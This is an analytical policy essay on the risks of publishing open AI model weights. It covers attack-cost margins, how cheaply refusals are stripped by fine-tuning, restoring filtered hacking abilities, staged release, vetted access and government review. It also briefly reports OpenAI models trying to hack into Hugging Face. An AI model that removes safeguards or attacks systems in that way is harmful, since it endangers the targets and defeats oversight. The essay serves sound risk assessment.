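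US export rules exclude published technology, as eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* sets out. If a cautious developer's weights were on the control list, this could give it an odd incentive to release them openly. It could post them publicly without a licence, but might need one to send them to ten vetted laboratories abroad that had agreed not to share them, because technology shared under such an agreement doesn't count as published. There is an exception for material that a developer sends to researchers with the intention of publishing it, though the wording seems to be meant for manuscripts and datasets. British guidance is stricter. HEECA's *When are items “decontrolled”?* (2022), written for university staff, warns that an intention to publish is not enough and that exporting controlled technology before publication may break the law.

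### Planning for a later attacker

The ICO tells organisations to reassess the risk of identification when new attacks appear, when someone releases data that could help to identify people, and before new recipients get access. An organisation that still holds the data can cut off access if it finds the risk too high, but a developer can't do the same for a model it has already published. The developer's assessment at the time of release therefore has to cover future attackers and the tools they will have.

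No regulator uses a formula for this, but a simple one makes the problem clearer. Suppose an attack costs *C* today, its cost halves every *h* months, and the attacker has a budget of *B*. After *t* months the attack costs *C* × 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>. The attacker can afford it when that figure falls to *B*, which happens after

*T* = *h* × log<sub>2</sub>(*C* / *B*)

months. If restoring a withheld ability costs $10 million today, the attacker has $100,000 and the cost halves every six months, the safety margin is about 40 months. The table gives the margin in months for the same $10 million attack with other budgets and halving times, all of them illustrative. The smallest and largest budgets are the limits that RAND assigns to hobbyists and to criminal syndicates.

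| Attacker's budget | Cost halves every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 40 | 80 | 159 |
| $100,000 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| $1 million | 10 | 20 | 40 |

Doubling the cost of an attack adds only *h* months to the margin, where *h* is the number of months it takes for that cost to halve. If the cost halves every six months, a defence that makes an attack ten times as expensive adds about 20 months.

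The margin is also proportional to *h*, but the published experiments on attack costs vary too much for *h* to be estimated from them. It may not have a single value, since an attacker pays for computing, skilled labour and data, and these costs may fall at different rates. AI agents could quickly reduce the labour needed while the price of rented chips falls slowly. Specialist data might stay expensive for years and then become free when somebody posts it online.

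The same sudden drop happens when someone restores a model's missing ability and publishes the result, because everyone else then pays only for the download. The formula should therefore use the budget of the richest attacker who might share the altered model, which could be far larger than a typical criminal's. In the example, replacing a $1,000 attacker with a $1 million one cuts the margin from 80 months to 20.

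A developer could use a range for *h* instead of a single figure. If *h* is between three and twelve months, the original 40-month margin becomes 20 to 80 months. Planning for 20 would be prudent, because a developer that wrongly counts on 80 can't take the weights back.

### Refusals and missing abilities

If an attack already costs less than the attacker's budget, there is no margin. Refusals have no margin because removing them from Kimi K2.5 took less than $500 of computing. A developer deciding whether to publish a model should assume that someone will remove its refusals and assess the model without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

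Leaving an ability out of training can be more effective, because the attacker has to find the data to put it back. If that costs $50,000 and the cost halves every six months, a hobbyist with $1,000 could afford it after about 34 months, while a syndicate with $1 million could afford it immediately.

An attacker can also leave this model alone and wait for another developer to publish one that has the ability. For hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that recent open-weight models perform about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the gap does not widen again, a hacking ability that only closed models have today could be free to download within seven months, so a 40-month margin on one model would give much less protection than it appears to.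 AISI measured only cyber abilities, and the gap may be different in biology.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. To measure the effect, it also trained a version with that material left in. Constantin reports the results of its in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
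|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, so the model Moonshot released was still much better at hacking than its predecessor. Presumably most of the improvement came from training on other subjects, such as ordinary programming, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

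Nobody appears to have published the cost of restoring the missing 9.5 points, but it might be fairly low. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model is built on the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. It therefore probably still has whatever its base had learned about hacking, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the start. But Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in that experiment, and training a model that large takes a lot of hardware.

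DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash already scored higher by Moonshot's own count, so the release didn't extend what freely available models can do. An attacker who only wanted the best score on this test would have no reason to repair Kimi K3.1 Pro, because they could download V4.1-Flash.

### The case for openness

In July 2026, much of the industry defended open weights in a letter to the US government. Microsoft organised the letter and 235 companies signed it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the letter to the surprise release of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models.

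Microsoft (2026) and the other signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that more teams can find and fix flaws when anyone can examine a model. They add that closed models can also be breached, or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. At least one case supports the first argument. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used open-weight models to help fight off OpenAI models that tried to hack into it, The Decoder reports.

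The signatories have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers that run open models. But others have also identified benefits. NTIA found in 2024 that open weights spread control of the market beyond a few large developers and let people use models without sharing data with others. An article in Just Security adds that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model, and that many can't afford to depend entirely on proprietary ones.

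Restricting open weights could also fail to achieve its purpose. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. An American ban would leave those models available. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority instead. A separate article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to identify their users, which would end open access, while doing little about domestic misuse.

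Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He agreed that open weights widen access and help competition, but he didn't accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Anthropic also has an interest here, because it sells access to closed models, but Amodei's argument seems right for biology. The letter's argument is stronger for software, because a company can often install a patch within days.

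### Marginal risk and small steps

Many supporters of openness argue that a release should be judged only by its marginal risk, because stopping it protects nobody from an ability that criminals can already download but takes the model away from everyone else. NTIA followed this approach in 2024 and recommended against restrictions because it found too little evidence to justify them, according to Public Knowledge's summary. The withdrawn US rule on weights and the European Code both exempt closed models that are weaker than an open one.

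Bengio and colleagues warned that many small steps can each meet the standard. Suppose a regulator allowed any release that scored no more than five percentage points above the best open model on Moonshot's hacking test. Eleven compliant releases could then raise the best open score from Kimi K3's 33.3% to 88.3%. Four laboratories that each published three models a year could do this in under a year.

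A regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline, for instance by comparing every release in 2027 with the open models available at the end of 2026. But it would eventually block models that add nothing to what people can already download from abroad. An absolute limit, like the High threshold that OpenAI used for gpt-oss, would also prevent this, but it has the same weakness once another developer publishes a model above the limit.

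More releases would pass if the baseline included closed models, since the best closed models are stronger than the best open ones. But a provider can monitor a closed model and cut off criminals, so it poses less danger than a published model with the same abilities. The baseline should therefore either exclude closed models or count them only to the extent that criminals can use them.

NTIA's recommendations complicate this, because NTIA also considered closed models good indicators of what open ones would later be able to do. If an open model will have a dangerous ability within seven months anyway, a developer that publishes one now only brings the danger forward by up to seven months. This argument is reasonable if the developer's competitors will publish regardless of what it does, but poor if they are all reasoning the same way, since each would then be citing releases that the others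 might not have made.

### Staged release, vetted access and delay

A developer can learn more about marginal risk through a staged release, in which it offers the model through its own service before publishing the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 this way on 16 July 2026, with the weights due by 27 July. In the interval, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated the model (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

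In the government tests, leading US models achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder, although Fortune (2026) had described Kimi K3 on launch day as comparable to Anthropic's Mythos. Kimi K3 did complete an entire simulated attack, with no active defenders, in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that, given initial access to the network, it could attack small and weakly defended companies by itself.

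This information was useful for deciding whether to publish, but the testers had no say in that decision. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot published the weights as planned, under a restrictive licence. A licence won't restrain criminals, though it may restrain a company with lawyers. Staging a release helps only if the developer would change its plans after a bad result, and eleven days is hardly enough time to retrain a model. Testers who can use only the API also can't try the fine-tuning attacks that become possible once the weights are released, so a developer should give some testers the weights or run those attacks itself.

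Vetted access means letting only selected people use the model. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public over safety concerns (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026), and Fortune reports that the US government initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners. Like the ICO's release to a defined group, vetted access lets the developer cut off a user who turns out to be dangerous. The developer loses this ability if it hands over the weights themselves, as Meta did with LLaMA. But some research requires the weights, and whoever selects the users may leave out small companies, universities and foreigners.

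The remaining option is to keep the model closed for some months and then publish it. The formula suggests that this delay is most useful for the models with the weakest protection. If general progress makes attacks cheaper, it does so whether or not this model is public. In the $10 million example, the attacker succeeds in month 40 whether the developer publishes immediately or six months later, so the delay achieves nothing unless defenders use the time. But if the only safeguards are refusals, misuse can begin on the day of publication, and a six-month delay postpones it by six months. Software makers could spend that time using the closed model to find and patch flaws.

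A delay should depend on results as well as the calendar. When Anthropic put off its next frontier model by six weeks in November 2026, Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic has no known plans to publish that model's weights. A developer that does plan to publish has more reason to make the same promise, because it cannot take the weights back after release.

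### Who sets the criteria

Developers use different criteria for release. OpenAI compared a version of gpt-oss that it had deliberately made more dangerous with both an absolute threshold and existing models. Moonshot compared its model with other open ones. Amodei wants governments to require tests before anyone releases a sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks, the last being the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. He would use the results to determine whether open models are more dangerous, and he would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

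The US government has taken a different approach in its voluntary review framework, which excludes open models and says explicitly that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. People briefed on the framework told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, developers would keep a model in a high-security environment and log who uses it.

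This reverses the ICO's priorities. The government most closely reviews the models that developers could still withdraw. Leaving open models alone after release makes some sense, since restrictions would achieve little by then, but it doesn't justify skipping the review beforehand. Officials may have noticed this, because they told companies in August that they were considering adding open models to the review, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

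Even a wider framework would have limited reach while it remained voluntary. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes AI lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (Qwen is Alibaba's family of models). Amodei accepts that his own proposal has this problem. He writes that testing would have to be global and include China to be effective, and he thinks this may be possible for biological weapons because preventing them is in China's interest too.
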